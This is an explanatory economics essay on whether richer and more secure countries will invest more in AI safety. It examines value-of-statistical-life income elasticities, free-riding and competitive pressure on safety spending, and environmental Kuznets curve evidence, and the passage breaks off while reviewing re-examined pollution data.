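# Does demand for AI safety rise with national wealth and security?

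## What it means for a country to demand AI safety

Demand for AI safety is how much money, time and technical capability people, companies or governments would give up to lower the chance that AI causes serious harm. Economists have measured demand for safety from more familiar dangers, such as car crashes, since at least the 1970s, mostly by looking at the extra wages workers get for risky jobs and at what buyers pay for safer products. They find that richer people pay more for safety. Some writers now extend that finding to countries and to catastrophes caused by AI.

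The simplest form of the argument is that rich and secure people pay more to avoid danger because they have more to lose and get less out of an extra dollar. It follows that rich and secure countries will put more into making AI safe than poor or threatened ones, and that an international agreement asking the same of every country will lose the poor and threatened ones unless it makes some allowance for them.

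The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, pointed out that wealth and safety from accident and disease had grown together between 1870 and 1970. Rob Wiblin applied the idea to AI in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Wiblin suggested that safety is "something of a luxury good", so a society that AI was making rich very quickly might choose to slow down. Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-run effects of AI, agreed that people might want this, but said opponents would have a safety argument of their own, that it would be frightening if other countries did not slow down too. Wiblin was talking about wealth and Shulman about security, and a country can have one without the other.

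### Willingness to pay, and how it moves with income

OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* defines willingness to pay for safety as the most that one could take from a person's income, in exchange for a given cut in the risk of death, without leaving that person worse off. Someone who would pay at most $40 for a smoke alarm has a willingness to pay of $40 for the protection it provides.

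Dividing willingness to pay by the size of the risk reduction gives the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* illustrates the arithmetic. If 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL measures how much money people would trade for small reductions in risk, not what a group would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

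Income elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity that goes with a 1% change in income. The LibreTexts chapter *The income elasticity of demand* gives the example of a person whose income rises by 10% and who buys 15% more magazines, which is an elasticity of 1.5. A normal good has an elasticity above zero, and a luxury good has one above one, so luxuries take up a growing share of the budget as income rises.

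Food is a normal good but not a luxury, because richer households spend more on it but a smaller share of their income. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, the poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $5,498 on food in 2024, or 33.0% of their income before tax, while the richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4%. Holidays tend to be a luxury, taking a larger share as income rises. A family whose income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, for example, might raise its holiday budget from $1,000 to $3,000, which is an increase from 2.5% to 3.75% of its income.

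So "richer countries pay more for safety" can mean two things. Let *Y* be income per person, *η* the income elasticity of spending on safety, and *k* a constant. If spending is *kY^η*, its share of income is *kY^(η−1)*, which rises with income only when *η* is greater than one. Suppose a country with an income of $10,000 per person spends $100 per person on safety, or 1%. A country five times as rich would then spend as follows:

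| Income elasticity | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $224 | 0.45% |
| 1.0 | $500 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | $1,118 | 2.2% |

The richer country pays more money in every row, but it gives up a larger share of its income only in the last. If the elasticity were 0.5, an agreement that charged every country 1% of its income would suit the poor country but not the rich one, the opposite of what one would expect from the simple argument.

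Writers sometimes blur the difference between normal and luxury goods. Wiblin explained "luxury" as something people want more of as they get richer, which describes any normal good. Earlier in the same conversation, Shulman used the word strictly, for medicine, on which people and countries spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. The OECD calls reductions in the risk of death a "normal" good without saying whether they are also a luxury, and researchers disagree about whether the measured income elasticity is above or below one.

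Most of the measurements concern the elasticity of the VSL, the value people put on each unit of risk reduction, but total spending also depends on what there is to buy. A country could double the value it puts on safety and still spend very little if nobody sold anything effective.

### What AI safety effort consists of

The effort includes research, testing before release, and safeguards and monitoring once a system is in use. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside them. Testing includes "red-teaming", where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by an Australian minister, lists most of these as "defensive capacity", along with institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear.

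Besides money for research, AI safety can require a developer to release a system later or make it less capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls the loss of capability a "safety tax", a term it takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Money helps with research and testing, but it does much less for a company or country that fears losing its place to a rival if it delays. Wealth and security therefore affect different parts of the effort, and a company or country might fund safety research generously while refusing to delay a release by a month.

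Much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who did not pay for it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the safety of AI systems as a public good, which means that people can benefit from it without paying, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. If a country prevents a catastrophe that would have crossed borders, every other country gains too. A country with one-twentieth of the world's people would pay the whole cost of prevention, but only about one-twentieth of the lives saved would be in that country. Others can also copy a research method once somebody has paid to find it, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that markets will supply too little exploratory safety research.

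Some safety measures, however, mainly benefit the country or firm that adopts them. A government that tests medical AI before its own hospitals adopt it keeps nearly all the benefit at home, and a firm whose product does not leak customers' data can charge for that. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* acknowledges that the temptation to free-ride depends on how safety affects what customers buy. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even competitors gain by exchanging certain safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because a few well-publicised accidents anywhere could turn the public against the technology everywhere. The private reward is probably weakest for preventing the largest disasters, which would be the main purpose of an international agreement.

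### Two benchmarks for underinvestment

People who say that a country underinvests in AI safety can mean either that it invests less than it would choose to if it faced no rival, or that it invests less than would be best for all countries together.

Suppose a testing programme would cost a country $1 billion and be worth $500 million to its own citizens and $10 billion to the world. A government that considers only its own citizens would turn the programme down whether or not it had a rival. It would meet the no-rival benchmark but fall short of the all-countries benchmark. If the programme were instead worth $2 billion to the country's citizens, a government that turned it down because a competitor would use the six months of testing to get ahead would fall short of both benchmarks.

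*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the free-riding in the first case, where each actor gains from the safety measures of others and would rather that others bore the burden. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the pressure behind the second case, where countries may trade safety against capability, particularly when they think that others are not adopting comparable measures. The two failures call for different remedies, because reassurance about a rival could correct a shortfall against the no-rival benchmark but would not change the behaviour of a country that simply relies on its neighbours' measures.

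A poor country can spend little on AI safety and still meet either benchmark. If its people have more urgent uses for the money, they might choose a small safety budget even if the country had no rivals. A small budget may also be best for everyone, with rich countries paying most of the cost. The all-countries benchmark is hard to apply here because it requires a way to weigh a dollar taken from a poor person against one taken from a rich person. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis, as the EPA points out, tests only whether the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and ignores who they are.

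A well-known estimate of the shortfall, which fits neither benchmark exactly, comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) multiplies a 1% risk of death by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. This gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per American, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). If the danger arises once in the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5–10% of income each year on reducing it. Jones concludes that "we" are very likely underinvesting, even with no weight on future generations. But this "we" is a single representative person who decides for everybody, so the calculation doesn't show whether rivalry, free-riding or inattention explains why so little is done.

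### Three comparisons that the argument merges

"Richer and safer countries will do more" runs together three comparisons, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A single country may come to care more about safety as it grows richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this case mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their planner decides how much consumption a whole civilization should sacrifice to lower its existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. "Safety is a luxury", they write, and under some conditions the risk first rises and then falls as the civilization grows richer (an existential risk Kuznets curve). The 2025 version of the paper also refers to a planner's willingness to pay. Because the model follows one civilization over time, it doesn't imply that Norway will do more about AI this year than India.

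Comparing rich and poor countries in the same year requires separate evidence from tracking one country as its income changes. The OECD uses an income elasticity both to adjust the value of a statistical life (VSL) from one country to another and to project it into the future, but it warns that countries with the same income may still differ in preferences, existing risks, culture and institutions. Income per person also doesn't measure how much a country can spend. China's is far below Switzerland's, but China has a far larger budget. Comparisons over time have a different problem, because the technology changes along with income, whereas all countries in a given year face much the same AI.

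Countries also differ in how threatened they are, which has no fixed relation to their wealth. South Korea is rich but has a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour, while Costa Rica is poorer and has no army. If the threatened countries in a sample were also the poor ones, a simple correlation between income and safety effort would partly reflect differences in security.

### From private preference to actual risk

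Even a solid finding about what individuals will pay for safety supports a prediction about AI only if five further assumptions hold.

1. **People who are richer, or who have less to fear from other directions, value a cut in their risk of death more highly.** Income and security need separate tests.

2. **The preference carries over to AI catastrophe.** The EPA deals in risk reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, from causes such as air pollution, for which there are records. Jones's 1% is ten times that, for an event that has never happened. People also have to believe in a danger before they will pay to avoid it.

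3. **Governments act on what people want.** Benefit-cost analysis is one channel. American agencies must carry it out for regulations with an economic impact of $100 million or more, although by the EPA's account most environmental laws do not require it and some forbid it. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments which applied this standard tool to catastrophes would do much more to prevent them, which implies that they do not yet apply it. The Australian Treasury lecture offers a reason: when prevention works nothing happens, and a minister gets little credit for that.

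4. **The policy survives competition.** Aschenbrenner had posted an early draft of the growth model online as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and a reader's comment beneath it quotes Shulman's objection that treating the world as one decision-maker means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that chose its policies collectively, Shulman noted, would have no nuclear arsenals. Countries that fear conquest will pay for dangerous technology however rich they are.

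5. **The effort lowers the risk.** In the lecture's simple model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences, and a growing economy can buy more of both. A country could double its spending on AI safety over a decade and end up in more danger, if over the same ten years it, or somebody else, had built systems that those defences could not contain.

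## How willingness to pay for safety changes with income

A richer person should be willing to pay more for the same small cut in the risk of death. Economic theory gives two reasons to expect this, and most of the evidence from wages and surveys supports it. How much more is much harder to estimate, and the size of the increase determines whether safety is a luxury or just a normal good.

### Why the VSL rises with wealth

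Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, sets out the standard model. A person with wealth *w* survives the year with probability *s*. Let *A(w)* be the utility, or wellbeing, that the wealth gives someone who lives, and *D(w)* the utility of leaving it to heirs. Expected utility is then

*U = s·A(w) + (1 − s)·D(w)*

If the chance of survival goes up by a tiny amount *ds*, the person gains *(A − D)·ds*. Paying a tiny amount *dw* costs *(s·A′ + (1 − s)·D′)·dw*, where *A′* and *D′* are the utility of one more dollar to a survivor and as a bequest. The most the person would pay is the amount at which the cost equals the gain, so

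*VSL = dw/ds = (A − D) / (s·A′ + (1 − s)·D′)*

In words, the VSL is the utility gained by surviving, divided by the expected utility of a dollar.

Wealth raises the VSL by increasing the numerator and reducing the denominator. An extra dollar is worth more to a living person than as a bequest, so the gap between *A* and *D* widens as wealth grows. Each further dollar also adds less utility than the one before, so a rich person loses less utility by giving up a dollar.

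Take an invented case in which *A* is the natural logarithm of *w*/1,000, *D* is zero and survival is almost certain. With $100,000, surviving is worth 4.6 units of utility and a dollar is worth 1/100,000 of a unit, so the VSL is about $460,000. With $200,000, surviving is worth 5.3 units, a dollar is worth half as much as before, and the VSL is about $1.06 million. Wealth has doubled and the VSL has gone up 2.3 times, mostly because money has become less precious. (Other dangers affect the VSL too, through *s*, but only slightly while survival is close to certain.)

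The model also implies that the income elasticity of the VSL is always greater than relative risk aversion (γ). This number, also called the curvature of utility, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The elasticity equals γ plus a second term that is always positive, because the gap in utility between living and dying widens as income rises. In the invented case, γ is 1 and the elasticity is about 1.2.

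If γ is 1 or more, safety must be a luxury. Hammitt cites one review that puts typical estimates of γ from financial behaviour at two or higher, and another that gives 0.5 to 2.5 as a reasonable range. Most direct measurements of the elasticity are well below two. Either people's financial choices are a poor guide to γ, or the VSL estimates are wrong, or the one-period model leaves out something important. Economists have proposed several ways to reconcile the numbers, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that applies γ from finance to safety.

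### What wages and surveys can measure

A 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of death isn't sold on its own, so researchers infer how much people would pay for it. One way is to compare pay in jobs with different death rates, adjusting for education, experience and the risk of injury. If one job pays $600 a year more than an otherwise identical job and its yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000 higher, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $6 million.

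Wage studies have the advantage of recording what people actually did. But *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) notes that it is hard to find data good enough to separate the price of risk from everything else that affects pay. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and retired people have no wage to study. Income elasticity is also hard to estimate this way, because a wage study already treats the wage as the thing to explain and so can't easily show how the VSL varies with it. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) describes how researchers get around this problem by pooling many wage studies and comparing the averages.

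The other method is to ask people what they would pay. Surveys can reach anyone and cover any cause of death, and the researcher can state the size of the risk exactly. Their main weakness, in the OECD's view, is that the choices are hypothetical.

What people say they would pay also varies too little with the size of the risk reduction. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries and found that a 1% larger reduction was associated with a VSL about 0.4% smaller. At that rate, people offer only about four times as much for a reduction ten times as large, though in theory they should offer close to ten times as much when the risks are small. A survey's VSL therefore depends partly on the size of the reduction the researcher asked about.

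Selective publication affects both methods. Researchers and journals tend to drop estimates that look too low, especially negative ones. Masterman and Viscusi found that this had inflated the largest survey values.

### The OECD's pooled estimates

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* contains the broadest collection of this evidence, with 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries between 1970 and 2023. The OECD regressed the logarithm of the VSL on the logarithm of GDP per person, so the coefficient is the income elasticity. It left out 93 negative estimates because negative numbers have no logarithm.

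| Comparison | Income elasticity | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates, income only | 1.109 | 0.668 to 1.550 |
| Controlling for method and age of the data | 1.016 | 0.539 to 1.494 |
| Different countries in the same year | 1.139 | 0.533 to 1.746 |
| The same country in different years | 1.622 | −1.542 to 4.787 |

On the first estimate, a country with 10% more income has a VSL about 11% higher, with an interval of roughly 7% to 16%. This is good evidence that the VSL rises with income across countries. It doesn't show whether the VSL rises faster than income, which would make safety a luxury, because the interval includes values below and above 10%.

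The OECD also ran the regressions separately for richer and poorer countries. In the low- and middle-income groups, the elasticity was between 1.16 and 2.14 and statistically significant, meaning such results would be unlikely if income had no effect. In the high-income group, it ranged from −0.6 to 1.5 depending on the model, and most estimates were not significant. This may be partly because rich countries have fairly similar incomes, which makes the effect of income harder to estimate.

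The elasticity also depends on how income is measured. Hammitt calculates that the United States is about 20 times as rich as Vietnam by GDP per person, but about 30 times as rich by household spending. If the American VSL were 20 times the Vietnamese one, the elasticity would be 1 using GDP and 0.88 using household spending.

### One country growing richer

A forecast that people will want more safety as AI makes them richer depends on the last row of the table, which compares the same country at two dates. That row is by far the least certain. At the bottom of its interval, doubling a country's income would cut the VSL by two-thirds, and at the top it would multiply the VSL by nearly 28. The OECD's table gives 1.622 and the text beside it gives 1.4, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only about 40% of the data could contribute to this estimate, and most of that came from a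 few countries where researchers had done many studies.

A handful of studies have followed one country directly:

- For the United States between 1940 and 1980, Hammitt and Robinson cite an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 from wages.
- For China, the OECD cites surveys from 2005 and 2016 that imply an elasticity of 3.
- For the Czech Republic, it cites two identical surveys five years apart that imply about 0.77.

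In *Is survival a luxury good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) found that the VSL implied by Taiwanese wages rose fivefold between 1982 and 1997, while household earnings rose by 60%. Without a correction for job choice, those figures imply an elasticity between two and five. But the VSL estimated from wages depends on which jobs workers choose, and the death rate at work fell by half over the same years. After correcting for job choice, Hammitt and colleagues put the elasticity between two-thirds and one, which means safety probably isn't a luxury good. The American estimate had no such correction.

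Attitudes to safety can also change for reasons unrelated to income. If food scandals, for example, made Chinese people more safety-conscious between 2005 and 2016, the figure of 3 would overstate the effect of income. In the OECD's more recent data, newer studies report lower VSLs than older ones once income and method are held constant, so attitudes can also shift the other way.

The recommendations chapter of the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* adopts an income elasticity of 1 for policy use, both between countries and over time. That is a reasonable convention for officials who need a number, but there is too little evidence on change over time to confirm it.

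### Is the elasticity lower in rich countries?

Hammitt and Robinson noticed in 2011 that the available estimates seemed to contradict each other. Surveys in rich countries that compared richer and poorer respondents gave elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.4, and a leading analysis of pooled wage studies gave 0.46 to 0.60. Studies over time and comparisons between countries gave figures well above one. Hammitt and Robinson attributed this to the elasticity falling as people get richer, and cited a study of American workers in which it was 2.24 near the bottom of the wage distribution and 1.23 near the top.

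Later studies have mostly found an effect in the same direction. In their 2017 analysis of wage studies, Viscusi and Masterman estimated the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Using survey data, Masterman and Viscusi estimated it at about 1.0 for countries with a VSL below $2 million and 0.55 to 0.85 for those above.

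Economists disagree about whether safety is a luxury for the poor. Hammitt and Robinson think it probably is. They took an American value per statistical life of $6.3 million, at an income of $46,000, and calculated the equivalent at $1,900, then the average income in sub-Saharan Africa. With an income elasticity of 0.5, the average person there would give up 7% of a year's income to lower the risk of death by 1 in 10,000. That seems implausible for people who struggle to buy food, since the same money could buy food or medicine that did far more good.

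High elasticities can also produce estimates that seem implausible. With an elasticity of 1.5, Hammitt and Robinson's method gives Ethiopia a VSL of $14,000, which is less than the roughly $18,500 an average Ethiopian could expect to earn over the rest of their life. Most economists would expect people to value their lives at more than their future earnings, although Hammitt later showed that the standard model doesn't require this.

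Masterman and Viscusi reply that nobody knows what share of income poor people "should" be willing to spend, so researchers should use what people report. By their preferred estimates for comparing countries, people in countries with incomes below $8,809 would give up 2.3% of income for a 1-in-10,000 cut in their risk of death, against 1.7% in the United States. Safety would then take a smaller share of income as people get richer, whereas a luxury takes a larger one.

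For growth within a country, Masterman and Viscusi recommend the lower of their two estimates for richer countries, 0.55, because many things that differ between countries stay the same within one. If they are right, a rich country that doubled its income would raise its VSL by only about 46%. With the OECD's 1.622, the VSL would triple. So Wiblin's suggestion that a society growing rich from AI would treat safety as a luxury depends on the evidence researchers disagree about most, and the studies of already rich countries mostly point against it.

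### Why global tables of the VSL can't settle it

*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of a statistical life (VSL) for 182 member states of the World Health Organization. These values can't be used to measure how the VSL changes with income, because they were calculated from income. Pega and colleagues divided an American VSL of $13.4 million by American income per person to get a ratio of 156, then multiplied every other country's income per person by that ratio. This method assumes an income elasticity of exactly 1.

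Their projected rise in the global average VSL, from $3.76 million in 2024 to $9.77 million in 2100, likewise restates a forecast of economic growth and adds no evidence about how people's preferences will change.

Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies of willingness to pay for safety across 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, and several of those studies had serious limitations. Most poor countries have no direct measurement.

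### A country with one-sixth of the income

If a country with an income of $85,000 per person has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, then a country with one-sixth of that income, about $14,200, would have a VSL of $10 million divided by 6^e, where e is the income elasticity of VSL.

| | VSL | VSL divided by income | Payment for a 1-in-10,000 cut | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
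| Richer country | $10 million | 118 | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 0.5 | $4.1 million | 288 | $408 | 2.9% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1 | $1.7 million | 118 | $167 | 1.2% |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1.5 | $0.7 million | 48 | $68 | 0.5% |

The poorer country would give up a larger share of its income than the richer country if the elasticity were 0.5, the same share if it were 1, and a smaller share if it were 1.5.

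Which column matters depends on how a safety measure is priced. Some costs are similar everywhere, such as the computer chips needed to test a large model. If a measure cost $300 per person and cut everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000, the richer country would want it, but the poorer one would want it only at an elasticity of 0.5. Other costs grow with the economy, such as the output lost by delaying a useful system. If the measure cost 1% of income instead, the poorer country would turn it down only at an elasticity of 1.5. So the simple argument that poor countries will hold back is quite strong for fixed-price measures but much weaker for delay.

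### Paying more for the same amount, and buying more

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people would pay for a given amount of safety, not how much safety they would choose to buy. Flores and Carson (1995) showed in *The Relationship Between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay* that the two can respond differently to income. For example, a rich person may buy far more bread than a poor one without being willing to pay much more for the same loaf.

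A simple case shows how. Suppose the most that someone would pay for one more unit of safety is *k·y^η·q^(−1/ε)*. Here *y* is income, *q* is the amount of safety the person already has, *η* is the income elasticity of willingness to pay and *k* is a constant. A high *ε* means that further units lose their value slowly. If each unit costs *c*, the person keeps buying until the next unit is worth exactly *c*, which gives

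*q = (k·y^η / c)^ε*

The income elasticity of the amount bought is therefore *η* times *ε*. If *η* is 0.8 and *ε* is 2, this elasticity is 1.6. When income doubles, the person is willing to pay 74% more for the same unit and buys three times as many units. Safety is a luxury in this case, even though the elasticity of willingness to pay is below one. If *ε* is 0.5 instead, the person buys only 32% more.

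Flores and Carson concluded that you can't infer the size, or even the sign, of the income elasticity of willingness to pay from the income elasticity of demand, or the reverse. They expected the elasticity of willingness to pay for public goods to be usually below 1, even for luxuries. People live partly on public goods that they don't buy, such as clean air, so a 1% rise in their cash income increases the total value of what they have by less than 1%. Flores and Carson also warned against estimating willingness to pay in one country by scaling another country's figure in proportion to income, because that assumes an elasticity of 1 without testing it.

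This helps the luxury argument when a government chooses its own level of AI safety. A rich government could then devote a growing share of income to safety even if its citizens' VSL rose slowly, provided that more spending kept buying real protection. But if an agreement offers every country the same cut in a shared risk, no country chooses the amount. The relevant measure is then how much each would pay for that cut, which VSL studies try to estimate.

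### From job accidents to an AI catastrophe

Almost all of this evidence concerns small, familiar risks to one person at a time, so it may not apply to an AI catastrophe.

What people would pay to avoid a small risk may not scale up to a large one. Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1-in-100 risk assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk. If the survey pattern that Masterman and Viscusi found held for risks that large, which nobody has shown, someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay only about $16,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. The VSL also becomes less reliable as the payment cuts into what a person needs to live on.

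The kind of danger may matter too. The OECD compared the VSL for deaths at work with the VSL for other causes, including viruses, climate and human-made disasters such as nuclear accidents. The VSL for human-made disasters was $2.0 million higher, with an interval from $4.5 million lower to $8.6 million higher, so people might value protection from such disasters much more or much less than protection from accidents at work. These results also compare only the level of the VSL, and don't show whether it rises faster with income for disasters than for car crashes.

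Fear of a new danger can greatly raise willingness to pay for safety, even if income doesn't change. In *Valuation of the Risk of SARS in Taiwan*, Liu, Hammitt and colleagues surveyed people during the spring 2003 epidemic and found VSLs of $3 million to $12 million, which were typical of rich countries and far above earlier estimates for Taiwan. They thought the high level of concern might explain the difference. But SARS was in the news every day and killing people nearby, and an AI catastrophe would be hard to picture in the same way until it had begun.

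People would probably pay more to prevent a catastrophe because it would also threaten their families. The standard model assigns some value to leaving money to heirs at death. If the heirs die too, that value disappears, and surviving becomes worth more relative to dying. Parents also tend to value their children's safety above their own. In a review cited by the OECD, they valued a reduction in a child's risk up to 4.66 times as much as a reduction in their own. A VSL that counts only a person's own risk would miss this added value.

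Disagreement about the danger could matter more than any of these, because people pay for the cut in risk they believe they are getting. In the two-country example, with an elasticity of 1, people in the richer country would each pay $100 for a safety measure if they thought it would lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. People in the poorer country, with one-sixth of the income, would each pay $167 if they thought it would lower theirs by 1 in 10,000.

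## Whether pollution falls as countries grow rich

Wage studies and surveys show what individuals would pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Pollution offers a test at the level of countries, because governments have spent decades deciding how much output to give up for cleaner air and water. The environmental Kuznets curve (EKC) is the hypothesis that pollution per person rises as a poor country grows richer, peaks at some level of income, and then falls. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had described a similar rise and fall in income inequality.

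If pollution follows this curve because richer people demand cleaner surroundings, dangers from AI might follow a similar curve. But pollution can also fall for reasons that have little to do with what people want.

### The regression and its turning point

Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, gives the standard test. With *E* for pollution per person and *Y* for GDP per person, researchers fit

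*ln E = a + b₁·ln Y + b₂·(ln Y)²*

The term *a* combines a fixed level for each country with a yearly change common to all of them. The curve is an upside-down U when *b₁* is positive and *b₂* is negative. A 1% rise in income changes pollution by *b₁ + 2b₂·ln Y* percent, and pollution peaks where that expression equals zero, at an income of

*exp(−b₁ / 2b₂)*

Suppose *b₁* is 4 and *b₂* is −0.2. Pollution then peaks where ln *Y* is 10, an income of about $22,000 per person. An extra 1% of income raises pollution by about 0.6% in a country with $5,000 per person and lowers it by about 0.4% in one with $60,000. If *b₂* were −0.18 instead, the peak would move to about $67,000, so a small error in estimating *b₂* moves the turning point a long way.

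The curve can also bend without pollution falling at any income countries have reached. Stern describes a 2014 study of carbon dioxide in which *b₂* was negative and highly statistically significant, but the average turning point was $378,000 per person, higher than any country's income.

### What Grossman and Krueger found

Environmentalists feared that growth from the North American Free Trade Agreement would pollute Mexico. In response to this dispute, the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air-quality readings from cities around the world. They found in 1991 that sulphur dioxide and smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000, roughly Mexico's income at the time. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1994) also covered river pollution. Most of its indicators got worse at first and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000.

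The World Bank spread the idea in its 1992 *World Development Report* and attributed the fall in pollution to demand: "As incomes rise, the demand for improvements in environmental quality will increase." According to Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002), some policymakers in developing countries took the message to be "Grow first, then clean up."

Stern reports that in the World Bank's own background research, clean water and sanitation improved steadily with income, and city air got worse and then better, but rivers, household waste and carbon dioxide emissions only got worse. Even if the curve was right, global pollution would keep rising for a long time. Some early estimates put the turning point close to the world's average income, which suggested that further growth would soon reduce pollution, but most people live on less than the average.

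### Why pollution might fall

Emissions depend on how much an economy produces, which industries it consists of, and how much each industry emits per unit of output. Suppose output doubles, a shift from steel to services cuts average emissions per unit of output by 10%, and better equipment halves what each industry emits per unit. Emissions fall to 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 of their old level, because the last two changes more than offset the growth in output.

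According to the studies that Stern reviews, most of the reductions in pollution came from changes in production techniques, especially equipment and processes designed to cut emissions. Changes in the mix of industries mattered in some countries at some times, but had a smaller effect on average.

Stern concludes that moving dirty factories abroad, a popular explanation for why rich countries got cleaner, played a weak role, if any. The explanation is hard to test. Rich countries may import goods whose production emitted a lot simply because poorer countries make the same goods with dirtier methods, not because any factory moved. Offshoring wouldn't help with a danger like AI catastrophe anyway, since moving a dangerous laboratory to another country wouldn't protect the country it left.

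Government policy works through all of these. A tax on emissions can shrink a dirty industry, make it install filters or drive it overseas. Cleaner techniques can also arrive without domestic policy, for example when a country imports engines designed for stricter foreign rules. Only policies that governments adopt because richer citizens want them are evidence about demand for safety. *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us* (2018) lists this demand as one of two dominant explanations of the curve, on the grounds that the environment is a luxury good and people in poor countries are unwilling to give up consumption for it.

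### When cleaning up becomes worth its cost

Economic theory gives a condition for this explanation to work. Imagine a government that weighs consumption against pollution on behalf of everyone. As the economy grows, each unit of pollution it permits yields more output, because there are more machines and workers to combine with it. But each unit of output is worth less to people who already have plenty. Stern cites a result that pollution rises with growth if, and only if,

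*1/σ > γ*

Here *σ* measures how easily other inputs can replace pollution in production, and *γ* is the curvature of utility, as before.

If *γ* is 2 and substitution is hard (*σ* = 0.25), then 1/*σ* is 4, which is greater than *γ*, and pollution rises. If engineers find better substitutes and *σ* increases to 1, pollution falls. The change comes from technology, while *γ* stays the same. If both numbers were constant, pollution couldn't first rise and then fall.

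Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, derives a turning point differently, from a limit on how dirty production can be. In a simplified version of the model, a country could produce *y* with its dirtiest technology, and it chooses a level of dirtiness *z* between 0 and 1. Consumption is *yz* and pollution is *yz²*. Lowering *z* from 1 to 0.9 cuts consumption by 10% and pollution by 19%.

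Suppose each unit of pollution does harm *B*, and an extra unit of consumption is worth *(yz)^(−γ)*. Slightly dirtier production is worthwhile as long as

*(yz)^(−γ) > 2Bz*

In a poor country, consumption is so valuable that this is true even at *z* = 1, so the country uses its dirtiest technology and pollution rises in step with income. Once income passes *(2B)^(−1/γ)*, cleaning up becomes worthwhile, and pollution is then proportional to *y^((1−γ)/(1+γ))*. If *γ* is 2, each doubling of income cuts pollution by about 21%. If *γ* is 1, pollution stays level, and if *γ* is 0.5, it keeps rising, but more slowly. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) describe the resulting path as an upside-down V, with its peak where the country first moves away from its dirtiest technology.

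This is the clearest form of the luxury argument, in which people's tastes stay the same and a country cleans up because it has become rich enough to afford it. But the model also implies that a country gives up a larger share of its potential output as it grows. With *γ* at 2, that share would be 37% at twice the threshold income and 60% at four times the threshold.

Spending on pollution control has not risen the way Stokey's model predicts. Brock and Taylor point out in *The Green Solow model* that it stayed a small fraction of GDP, without much of an upward trend. That looks more like spending on an ordinary normal good than on a luxury. This isn't quite a fair test of Stokey's model, because better technology would have let countries buy more cleanliness for the same money. But in that case, much of the improvement in air quality is due to technology.

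Timing is also a problem for threshold models. *The Green Solow Model* explains that emissions in such a model move in proportion to output until policy begins, so emissions per unit of output shouldn't start falling until then. But American carbon emissions per unit of GDP had been falling steeply since long before the early 2000s, when emissions per person began their steep decline.

Brock and Taylor propose an alternative explanation that requires no change in demand. In their model, countries spend a constant share of output on pollution control while technology keeps improving, so emissions can rise in a poor country that is growing quickly and fall once its growth slows. Stern also doubts parts of this, since the model doesn't explain why the share should be constant, and poor countries haven't reliably grown faster than rich ones. Still, the model shows that pollution can rise and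 then fall as a country grows richer, even if wealth never makes people spend a larger share of their income on the environment.

### Whether the curve survives better data

Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, re-examined the air-quality readings that Grossman and Krueger had used. The agencies that kept the data had since removed duplicates, corrected errors and added ten more years of data. The number of sulphur dioxide observations rose from 1,352 to 2,381. Where Harbaugh and colleagues could match old readings with new ones, the correlation was only 0.75.

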